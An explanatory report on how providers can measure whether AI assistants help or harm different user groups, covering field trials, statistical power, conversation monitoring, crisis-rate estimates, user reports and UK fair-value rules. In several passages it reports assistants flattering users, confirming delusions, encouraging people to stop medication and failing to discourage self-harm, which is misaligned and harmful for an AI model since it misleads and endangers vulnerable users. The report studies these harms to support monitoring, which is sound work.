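In an experiment in Argentina, AI helped less educated adults more than better educated ones. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, studied 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group, 520 people, had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course. The other 654 had completed more than half of one.

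Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to diagnose the problem and propose a solution in a written reply. A random half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The average scores below are in standard deviations, with the less educated group's score without AI set to zero:

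| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| With AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Gain from access to AI | 1.24 | 0.83 | |

The assistant helped both groups and closed 75% of the gap. The remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to chance. About 13% of the people without the assistant seem to have used AI anyway, so the true gains may be larger than those in the table.

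Right after the task, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone about the same business problem. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The gap between education groups was 0.20 among people who had used the assistant and 0.30 among those who had not, but the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. Unlike Bastani and colleagues' students, these participants did no worse once the AI was gone. However, the questions tested what they remembered from a few minutes earlier, not whether they could solve a new problem.

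Among participants who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task scored 0.67 standard deviations higher in this follow-up than those who finished quickly. The researchers did not randomise time spent, so the slower participants may have scored higher because they were more conscientious.

An AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers and may have favoured AI-written text. Two economics students independently graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used the assistant, and their scores closely matched the model's.

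### Customer service at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found gains for weaker workers and losses for the strongest. The trial covered 5,940 customer-service agents who had less than a year in the job and dealt with refunds and deliveries for the Chinese retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 of them an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents could send the suggested text, edit it or ignore it. They used the assistant in about 29% of chats on an average day.

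Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The researchers then divided agents into fifths by their average rating before the trial:

| Fifth, by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating | Customers returning within three days |
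|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −6.4% | +0.81 | No clear change |
| Second | −10.4% | +0.19 | No clear change |
| Middle | −10.9% | +0.08 | No clear change |
| Fourth | −7.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest | −3.9% | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

All five groups identified problems faster, so an evaluator who measured only that would have missed the decline in the top group's service. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' way of working. When these agents used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. The researchers describe this evidence only as consistent with disruption.

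The rating effects at the two extremes are probably exaggerated. An agent can land in the lowest fifth partly through a run of difficult customers, and her ratings will then tend to recover with or without AI (regression to the mean). Comparing agents with others from the same fifth who lacked the assistant would remove the problem, but the published equations contain one daily trend for all agents rather than a separate trend for each fifth. In the lowest fifth, the average rating of agents with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98. That increase of 0.80 is almost the same as the estimated effect of 0.81, so the estimate subtracts nothing for recovery that would have happened anyway.

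The general pattern is still credible because other research supports it. Lobentanzer cites a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes did worse work.

### Why the trials disagree

Weaker users may gain more just because they have more room to improve. This fits the Alibaba trial, where the top agents already averaged 4.0 out of 5. In Argentina, about 21% of the more educated participants with AI scored near the maximum, so the scale may have hidden some of their gains. But room to improve can't explain the Kenyan result, because the weaker businesses had the most room to improve and still did worse.

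The type of task better explains who gains and who loses. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials, observes that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or works on tasks where its output is reliably good. Gaps tend to widen, or users are harmed, when people must decide for themselves which AI output to accept.

The three trials' set-ups fit this pattern. The Argentine researchers had loaded the business report into the assistant, so it had the facts it needed. About 64% of the participants who used it pasted its text into their answers, and less educated participants were more likely to do so. Copying worked well because the copied text was usually good. Alibaba's agents followed fixed procedures that limited what they could offer a customer. In Kenya, the assistant had only the information the owner typed in, and a bad choice among its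 suggestions could lose the owner money.

The trials also differed in country, users, model and length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task. The closest thing to a direct test cited in *Verified, not generated* is an experiment on management consultants. On tasks within the model's capability, AI narrowed the difference between stronger and weaker consultants. On a task beyond that capability, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Newer models can do more, so advice that was unreliable in 2023 may be reliable now. A provider therefore can't assume that the Kenyan result would recur.

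The trials also measured different things. The Argentine and Alibaba researchers assessed work that people produced with AI available, while Otis and colleagues measured how the users' own businesses performed. A provider could therefore find that its assistant narrows gaps in the quality of users' work without knowing whether it narrows gaps in their incomes.

### Chatbot use and loneliness

Experiments on wellbeing can be harder to interpret, because some of the data may come from random assignment and some from people's own choices. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025) reports the four-week study of 981 people mentioned earlier. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging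 voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or on any subject).

In the updated version of the paper, the researchers found no significant effect of these assignments on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, whichever version they had. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it socially, also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

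The results for heavy users are associations, because the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so even the randomised part can't show whether they would have been better off without one. A provider could test the effect of heavy use by inviting a random half of its heaviest users to set a daily limit and comparing their loneliness with that of the other half. This would be an encouragement design, since people could decline the invitation.

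### How many users a group comparison needs

Comparing effects between groups takes far more people than measuring an average effect. Take a trial of *N* users, half of whom get the assistant, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the outcome. The variance of the estimated overall effect, which measures how much chance could move it, is 4*σ*²/*N*. If a group makes up a share *p* of users, the variance of the difference between its effect and everyone else's is:

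4*σ*²/(*pN*) + 4*σ*²/((1 − *p*)*N*) = (4*σ*²/*N*) × 1/(*p*(1 − *p*))

The last factor is how many times larger the sample must be to detect a difference between the two groups' effects than to detect an overall effect of the same size. For two equal halves, it is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. For a group that is 5% of users, it is 1/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.

For example, consider a 2-point effect on a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, a simple trial would need these numbers:

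| What the trial must detect | Multiplier | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| An overall effect of 2 points | 1 | 3,100 |
| A 2-point difference between two equal halves | 4 | 12,600 |
| A 2-point difference between 5% of users and the rest | 21 | 66,000 |
| A 2-point difference between 1% of users and the rest | 101 | 317,000 |

If the difference between groups is only half as big as the overall effect, each of the last three figures must be four times larger. An experiment with two groups of equal size would then need about 50,000 users.

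A provider can reduce these numbers by recruiting more people from the small group. If it enrols equal numbers from the 5% group and from everyone else, the multiplier falls from 21 to 4. Cruces and colleagues did something similar by recruiting each education group separately. Otis and colleagues managed with only 640 businesses partly because they surveyed them three times before the trial and four times afterwards and adjusted for earlier performance, which removed much of the random variation.

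### False alarms from testing many groups

An evaluator who doesn't know which group an assistant harms may want to test for harm in many groups. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) caution in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that such searches can produce unreliable findings unless they are well designed.

Even if an assistant has no effect on anyone, an evaluator who tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level has this chance of at least one false alarm:

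1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each result must reach a p-value of 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to just under 5%. However, the stricter threshold makes the evaluator more likely to miss a group that the assistant harms.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, because it aims to limit the share of false alarms among the findings instead of preventing every one. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Otis and colleagues used it on three tests of whether the assistant's effect varied between groups:

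| Groups compared | Original p-value | Calculation | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker businesses | 0.01 | 0.01 × 3/1 | 0.03 |
| Men and others | 0.24 | 0.24 × 3/2 | 0.36 |
| Frequent and infrequent ChatGPT users | 0.52 | 0.52 × 3/3 | 0.52 |

Only the difference between stronger and weaker businesses remained significant.

These corrections work only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. With pre-registration, researchers publish their main outcomes, groups and methods before they see the results. Cruces and colleagues, for instance, registered their definition of the two education groups in advance, so they couldn't choose the dividing line that gave the most striking result. Researchers can still look for other patterns, but readers can tell which tests were planned and which patterns were noticed afterwards and need confirming with new users.

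Shrinkage deals with a related problem, which is that small groups often produce extreme estimates by chance. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves uncertain estimates further. The weight on the group's own result is:

variance of true effects between groups ÷ (that variance + the estimate's squared standard error)

Suppose the overall effect is a gain of 2 points, and true effects vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2. One small group appears to lose 6 points, with a standard error of 4. The weight on the group's own result is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. That result is 8 points below the average, so the group's adjusted effect is 2 − 0.2 × 8, a gain of 0.4 points. If the group were 16 times larger, its standard error would be 1 and the weight would be 0.8, so the same 6-point loss would be adjusted to a loss of 4.4 points.

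Shrinkage moves a small group's estimate towards everyone else's, which makes a false alarm less likely but can hide real harm to that group. An evaluator who sees an apparent loss of 6 points should therefore report the original estimate alongside the shrunken one and recruit more people from the group.

In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two trials of filters that hid offensive content on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each trial had 100,000 users, and the researchers found almost no effects. Nextdoor released the first filter in five waves in 2022, giving it to a random half of the eligible users in each wave. Users with the filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments, but the researchers found no effect on 11 other measures, including visits, posts and reactions.

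An average effect of zero could have hidden opposite effects in different groups, as it did in Kenya. So Grüning and Katsaros divided users by how often they had visited, whether they had posted, and whether they had seen offensive comments before the trial. The filter's effect did not differ significantly between groups on any measure.

The second trial's filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. The researchers again found no change in how much people visited, read or posted, overall or in any of seven groups. The comments people saw became slightly less toxic in four of the groups, as did the posts that very active visitors saw. The researchers ran 91 tests (13 measures in each of seven groups), so four or five false positives would be unsurprising, although a filter could also be expected to reduce toxicity a little.

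The search could still have missed an effect in a small group. Only 2,689 users in the second trial's group analysis had posted in the month before the trial began. The researchers could detect an effect among them as reliably as one across all 100,000 users only if it were about six times as large. They also measured only what people did on Nextdoor, so a filter that made some users feel safer or happier without changing their behaviour would have appeared to do nothing.

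## Monitoring a whole user population from records and reports

Trials can show whether an assistant changes people's lives, but they take months, need willing participants and may miss harm to a small group. A provider can also use records of its users' conversations to estimate each week how often signs of trouble appear and in which groups. These records cover far more people than any trial, but they mostly contain indicators rather than outcomes, and they exclude people who don't use the assistant.

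### Six steps from conversations to group rates

Suppose a provider wants to know how often users put off seeing a doctor because of something its assistant told them. A monitoring system could work like this:

1. Sample conversations. Picking conversations at random over-represents heavy users. If 10% of users have 20 conversations a week and the rest have two, the heavy users account for 53% of all conversations. The provider can instead pick users at random and take all their conversations from that week. It should pick extra users from small groups, because a random million users would include only 10,000 from a group that makes up 1% of the total. If 0.15% of those 10,000 had the problem, the provider would find about 15 cases, give or take 8.
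2. Classify them with a model. A language model reads each conversation and checks it against a written definition, such as "the user decides to wait after the assistant calls a symptom harmless". People label some of the same conversations so that the provider can measure the model's errors.
3. Remove identifying detail. The system keeps the model's label and perhaps a short description, and drops names, places and employers. A random code replaces the account name, so that the system can still tell which conversations belong to the same user.
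4. Aggregate by user and group. The system counts the users with at least one flagged conversation and divides by the number of users in the group, which it may have had to infer. It withholds figures for very small groups, since a total for three people in one town could identify them.
5. Compare over time. The provider repeats the measurement with the same definition and the same classifier. If it has to replace the classifier, it should run the old and new ones on the same conversations to see how much the switch alone changes the rate.
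6. Investigate. When a group's rate rises, someone has to find out why, which usually means reading conversations. This can take more staff than a provider has assigned to it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, is an early example of a system for monitoring a whole user population while protecting privacy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) explain how they used it. A language model writes a short description of what happened in each conversation. The system converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and groups them into clusters. A model then summarises each cluster, and the researchers read the summaries instead of the conversations.

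Clio can reveal problems that nobody thought to define in advance, but its summaries lose information. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries were not entirely faithful to the conversations. Removing personal details can also remove clues that would explain a gap between groups, such as a regional word that the assistant keeps misunderstanding.

### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

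Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's consumer app, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they divided into three types:

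- Reality distortion potential. The conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In a severe case, the assistant confirms a delusion, for example about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion potential. The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential. The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

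Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type. In a validation test, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case graded as severe counts as a match. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

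Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two types were lower but still above one in 10,000. When the researchers included moderate cases and combined the three types, the rate depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
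| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, so an overall rate would mostly reflect safer uses. The study reports rates by topic rather than by user group, and its closest substitute for a user group is a measure of vulnerability. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common where vulnerability was greater. But the same model graded both from the same text, so related errors might account for part of the link.

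The researchers also looked for signs that users had already been affected, such as regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many people never return to tell the assistant what happened. But classification errors could inflate the figures. The classifier checked for regretted actions only in conversations already flagged for action distortion potential, of which the researchers describe about 13,000. If it wrongly detected regret in 2% of those, errors would account for nearly all 270 cases.

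To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret. A provider that relied on ratings would therefore miss the people who had been misled without realising it.

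The share of rated conversations with these problems rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rates also increased within those topics. Different people may also have been giving ratings. Suppose 200 of 10,000 rated conversations have a problem, a rate of 2%. If models improve and 4,000 ratings complaining about basic errors disappear, the same 200 conversations make up 3.3% of the remaining 6,000. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause. They had to use rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, which protects users but makes long comparisons harder.

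The researchers acknowledge that they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Seventy-six severe cases in 100,000 conversations could therefore involve anywhere from one person to 76. The study also can't show whether someone who let Claude write one difficult message went on to rely on it for every decision.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI has published estimates for both users and messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, includes these figures:

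| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that the rates correspond to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal plans.

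Counting users shows how many people may be in trouble, while counting messages gives more weight to people who write a lot. Suppose 10,000 users send 50 messages each in a week, and 15 of them each send five messages about suicide. The rate is 0.15% of users but only 0.015% of messages. If those 15 people each send ten messages about suicide out of 50 the following week, the message rate doubles but the user rate stays the same, so a provider that tracked only users would miss the change. OpenAI's two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

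The share of users who show signs also depends on the period measured. If the same 0.15% of users show signs every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%. If every user instead has an independent 0.15% chance each week, about 7.5% will show signs at least once in a year (1 − 0.9985⁵²).

Without figures for comparable non-users, these estimates don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to anyone's distress. They also combine all users, so they can't show whether signs of crisis are more common among teenagers or people writing in a particular language.

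Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months to a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports 900 million weekly users and new tests with simulated conversations, but no new rates. With that many users, the old rate of 0.15% would mean 1.35 million people a week. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic. The evaluation measures how assistants respond to people in crisis and does not estimate how many users are in one. According to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

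OpenAI warned in 2025 that its definitions and methods would change, and that future measurements might not be directly comparable with that year's rates.

### False alarms when the problem is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of users in each of two groups are truly at risk, and the classifier's sensitivity is 80% in both. Its specificity is 99.9% in group A and 99.8% in group B:

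| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Users truly at risk | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| At-risk users flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 999 | 1,997 |
| Share of users flagged | 0.22% | 0.32% |
| Share of flags that are false | 45% | 62% |

In group A, the classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000 users who are not at risk, yet nearly half of its flags are false. Group B appears to have a 45% higher rate of risk, although the true rates are identical. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in a footnote to its estimates, comparing its classifiers to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity behind its figures.

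A difference in specificity this small could easily arise in practice. The classifier might misread a dialect or a song lyric, or one group might write more. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, each week it will flag about 0.1% of users who send 100 messages and 0.2% of those who send 200, which is enough on its own to produce the gap between groups A and B.

A provider that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. Let *p* be the true rate and *f* the share of users flagged. The flags consist of true cases that the classifier caught and other users it flagged by mistake:

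*f* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A, this is (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.15%. Group B's rate, calculated with its own specificity of 99.8%, is also 0.15%. Using group A's specificity for both groups would leave most of the false gap, so the provider has to measure the errors separately for each group.

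The correction is very sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. If a provider assumes 99.9% when the true specificity is 99.85%, its corrected estimate will be 0.21% instead of 0.15%. If the true specificity is 99.95%, the estimate will be 0.09%. To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 380,000 users who are not at risk.

Checking a sample of the flagged users takes much less work. If reviewers read the conversations of 400 flagged users in each group, they should find that about 55% of the flags are correct in group A and about 38% in group B. Multiplying each group's share by its flagged rate gives 0.12% for both groups, which removes the false gap.

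That check won't reveal cases that the classifier missed. If people in group B express despair less directly, the classifier might catch only half of the true cases in that group. Group B would then appear safer than group A even after reviewers had removed every false flag. To detect this, the provider needs another way to identify at-risk users, such as a voluntary questionnaire.

### Linking conversations to users' symptoms

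Sehgal and colleagues, whose depression classifier was too weak for screening, also compared how people with more and fewer depressive symptoms use ChatGPT. They analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada. The donors completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks, and 195 of them scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

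| | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 11 pm and 5 am | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations seeking support | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Health conversations in which ChatGPT suggested professional help | 16.0% | 16.9% |

The support-seeking figures come from a subset of conversations, at least half of which were about health, so they are higher than they would be across all conversations. A language model assigned most of the labels, and the researchers call those labels exploratory.

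The differences are mostly in what users brought to ChatGPT. People with more symptoms brought different problems, and after adjusting for topic and other factors, the researchers found no clear evidence that ChatGPT flattered them more. But equal treatment may not be enough for people with greater needs. Those with more symptoms sought support about twice as often, yet ChatGPT suggested professional help at about the same rate. Many health questions need no referral, so we can't tell from these figures how often ChatGPT should have suggested one. Sehgal and colleagues note that someone who keeps returning for support may look ordinary in any one exchange, even though their history shows the pattern.

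The study can't show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms. Someone with depression may write to ChatGPT at 2 am because they can't sleep, and writing at that hour may also make their sleep worse. The first case is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. The questionnaire covered only two weeks, so it can't show how people felt when they started using ChatGPT.

### A year with Character.AI

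Researchers can get better evidence about what came first by surveying the same people more than once. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters and other personas. About a year later, they invited the same users to a second survey, and 439 took part.

About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website the researchers had used to recruit them. The people who returned differed from those who did not. Men, people with higher wellbeing, and people who used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return. Single people were more likely to return, so their share rose from 41% of the first sample to 52% of the second.

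This makes simple averages misleading. Mean life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Those who returned tended to have lower wellbeing from the start, so researchers must compare the same people at both times to measure change.

Missing participants can make the rate of harm very uncertain. Suppose the app had harmed 20% of the 439 people who returned, or 88 people. The true rate in the original sample would be 7% if none of the 743 missing people had been harmed, and 70% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey answers alone aren't enough to determine where the true rate falls between them. Zhang and colleagues narrowed the uncertainty with a statistical correction based on each person's estimated chance of returning. They acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias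 from factors they didn't measure.

After these adjustments, people who used chatbots more intensively at the time of the second survey had lower wellbeing, even allowing for their wellbeing a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. But intensive use at the start was not directly associated with wellbeing a year later. The researchers found only a small indirect association through continued use, with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of extra use at the start.

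Reverse causation remains possible because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone whose relationship ended in the tenth month might feel worse, see fewer people and turn to a chatbot for company, even if the chatbot had done no harm. The researchers tested how much the timing mattered by simulating people's use between the two surveys. The association with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. That would happen if unhappiness led to use, or if recent use does more harm than earlier use. With a third survey, researchers could compare use in the middle of the period with wellbeing at the end, which would help.

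### When the mix of users changes

Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues could still ask them how they were, but a provider watching only its active users would have lost about a quarter of this sample. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. If unhappy users leave, the average wellbeing of the remaining users will rise even if nobody feels better. Similarly, the share of users showing signs of dependence will rise if the most dependent users stay while others leave.

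New users also change the figures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the product's user base is becoming more global and more diverse. Suppose an assistant becomes safer for both of its user groups while the group with the higher rate of problems grows:

| | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year: share of users | 80% | 20% | |
| Last year: rate of problems | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.14% |
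| This year: share of users | 60% | 40% | |
| This year: rate of problems | 0.09% | 0.27% | 0.16% |

The rate fell by a tenth in each group, but the overall rate rose by 16% because group B now makes up more of the total. The provider can separate the two effects by applying last year's shares to this year's rates, which gives 0.8 × 0.09% + 0.2 × 0.27% = 0.126%, a fall of a tenth. The unadjusted rate of 0.16% is still useful for deciding how many support staff to employ, since it reflects how many people now have the problem.

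Standardising in this way corrects only for differences the provider has recorded. If new users are lonelier than earlier ones but similar in age and country, adjusting for age and country won't correct for the difference in loneliness. The provider can also follow everyone who joined in a particular month, including those who leave, and compare them at the same point in their use with people who joined a year later. This avoids mixing long-standing users with new ones, although people who join in different years may still differ.

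### Reports from users themselves

Users can describe consequences that never appear in a conversation, such as a lost job or a missed diagnosis. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standing system for collecting such accounts. People report specific experiences with an AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns lead to agreed action. The administrator could be the provider, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

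Their model is the US reporting system for vaccine side effects. Officials compare how often people report a condition after a vaccine with how often it would normally occur, and investigate when the reported rate is unusually high. For an AI system, an administrator could also look for a subgroup that is harmed disproportionately often, such as financially healthy Black applicants whom a lending algorithm rejects more often than others.

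Informal reports have already led a provider to act. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and users posted examples of it encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem was easy to illustrate and affected many kinds of users, so posts about it spread widely. A fault that affected only a few people, or was dull to read about, might never have attracted attention.

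The number of reports depends on how many people use the product, how often it harms them, and how likely they are to report the harm. Suppose an assistant harms 1% of group A and 2% of group B, and 10% of those harmed in group A report it, but only 3% in group B do. For every 10,000 users in each group, the administrator will receive ten reports from group A and six from group B, so group B will appear to be doing better even though it is harmed twice as often. An administrator could estimate the reporting rates by surveying a random sample of each group and asking whether people had a problem and whether they reported it.

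Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, try to separate these factors using public data. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who sought support:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
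| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the total number of harmful responses rose, but the rate per conversation fell. The totals are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every chatbot and to both years, so the estimated growth in conversations comes entirely from growth in users. They also took the rates of harmful responses from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, which OpenAI warns are not representative of ordinary use. The true number of harmful responses is probably lower, though the direction of the trend could still be right. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, their model gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell.

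Social media offers many more reports than incident databases do, but with less control over who writes them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 about AI harms. It sorted these into 12 categories and 47 narrower types, including some missing from standard lists of risks. One growing concern was grief after a company discontinued an AI companion.

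In a check of 100 posts, 70% of those the model had flagged were about AI harms. The researchers also report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts. But half of the checked posts were flagged, compared with about a tenth of the full collection. The 97% is based on one missed post among the 50 unflagged ones. At that rate, the model could have missed as many as 100,000 relevant posts in the full collection. It would then have found about 80% of the relevant posts, although a single missed post is too little evidence for a precise estimate.

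Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the number of posts can't show which groups suffer most. Rowe and colleagues present their results as early warnings for other researchers to investigate, not as estimates of how common each harm is.

### Detecting risk instead of harm

An affectionate message from an assistant could comfort one user and deepen another's isolation. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, therefore argue that providers should track how often an assistant does specific things that could plausibly contribute to harm. The Microsoft researchers chose eight such behaviours, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships, and promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence.

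The detector needs only the assistant's replies, so it doesn't have to guess whether a user is depressed, and it measures behaviour that the provider can change. To save compute, a simple classifier first picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model checks only those. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, this reduced the large model's checks by 97.1%.

In a test against human labels, 86% of the combined system's detections were correct and it found 76% of the true examples, averaged across the eight behaviours. Many of the test replies came from prompts designed to provoke these behaviours, so a larger share of the detections would probably be false in ordinary conversations, where the behaviours are rarer. In another collection of conversations, detections of different behaviours clustered in the same reply or in neighbouring ones. A provider could therefore give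 more attention to a run of detections than to a single one.

A lower count of risky behaviours doesn't show that users are better off, because Akpinar and colleagues chose the behaviours for their plausible links to harm and did not measure the harm itself. Two groups with equal counts could also have different outcomes. Suppose each group receives ten replies a month in which the assistant claims to have feelings. If one group is mostly isolated people who come to depend on the assistant, and the other is mostly people who find the claims silly, the detector will show no difference between them.

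A provider could test the link by reducing one of these behaviours for a random half of its users and surveying both halves several months later. If wellbeing improved among isolated users and stayed the same among others, the provider would know that detecting the behaviour was a sign of harm only for isolated users.

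## Fair value: what each group pays and what it gets

Two groups of users can benefit equally from an assistant while one pays more for it. Outcome figures alone won't show this, so the Consumer Duty also has rules on fair value.

### How a firm must assess value

Under the rules, in PRIN 2A.4 of the FCA handbook, a product provides fair value if the amount a customer pays is reasonable relative to the benefits the customer can reasonably expect. The firm that designs a product must assess its value before selling it and review the assessment regularly afterwards. It must consider at least:

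- the product's benefits and quality
- its limitations, such as exclusions in an insurance policy
- the total price a customer can expect to pay, including charges that only some customers incur, such as late fees, and non-financial costs
- whether vulnerable customers are less likely to receive fair value

The firm may also consider its own costs and what competitors charge. It can't substitute customers' opinions of the price for its own assessment.

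Non-financial costs include personal data and permission to use it. The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* adds customers' attention and the time and effort it takes them to buy, switch or cancel a product. The FCA had found firms that routinely bought and sold customer data but couldn't explain how customers got fair value in return. A firm must at least describe how non-financial costs affect what the customer gets overall, though it doesn't have to put a money value on them.

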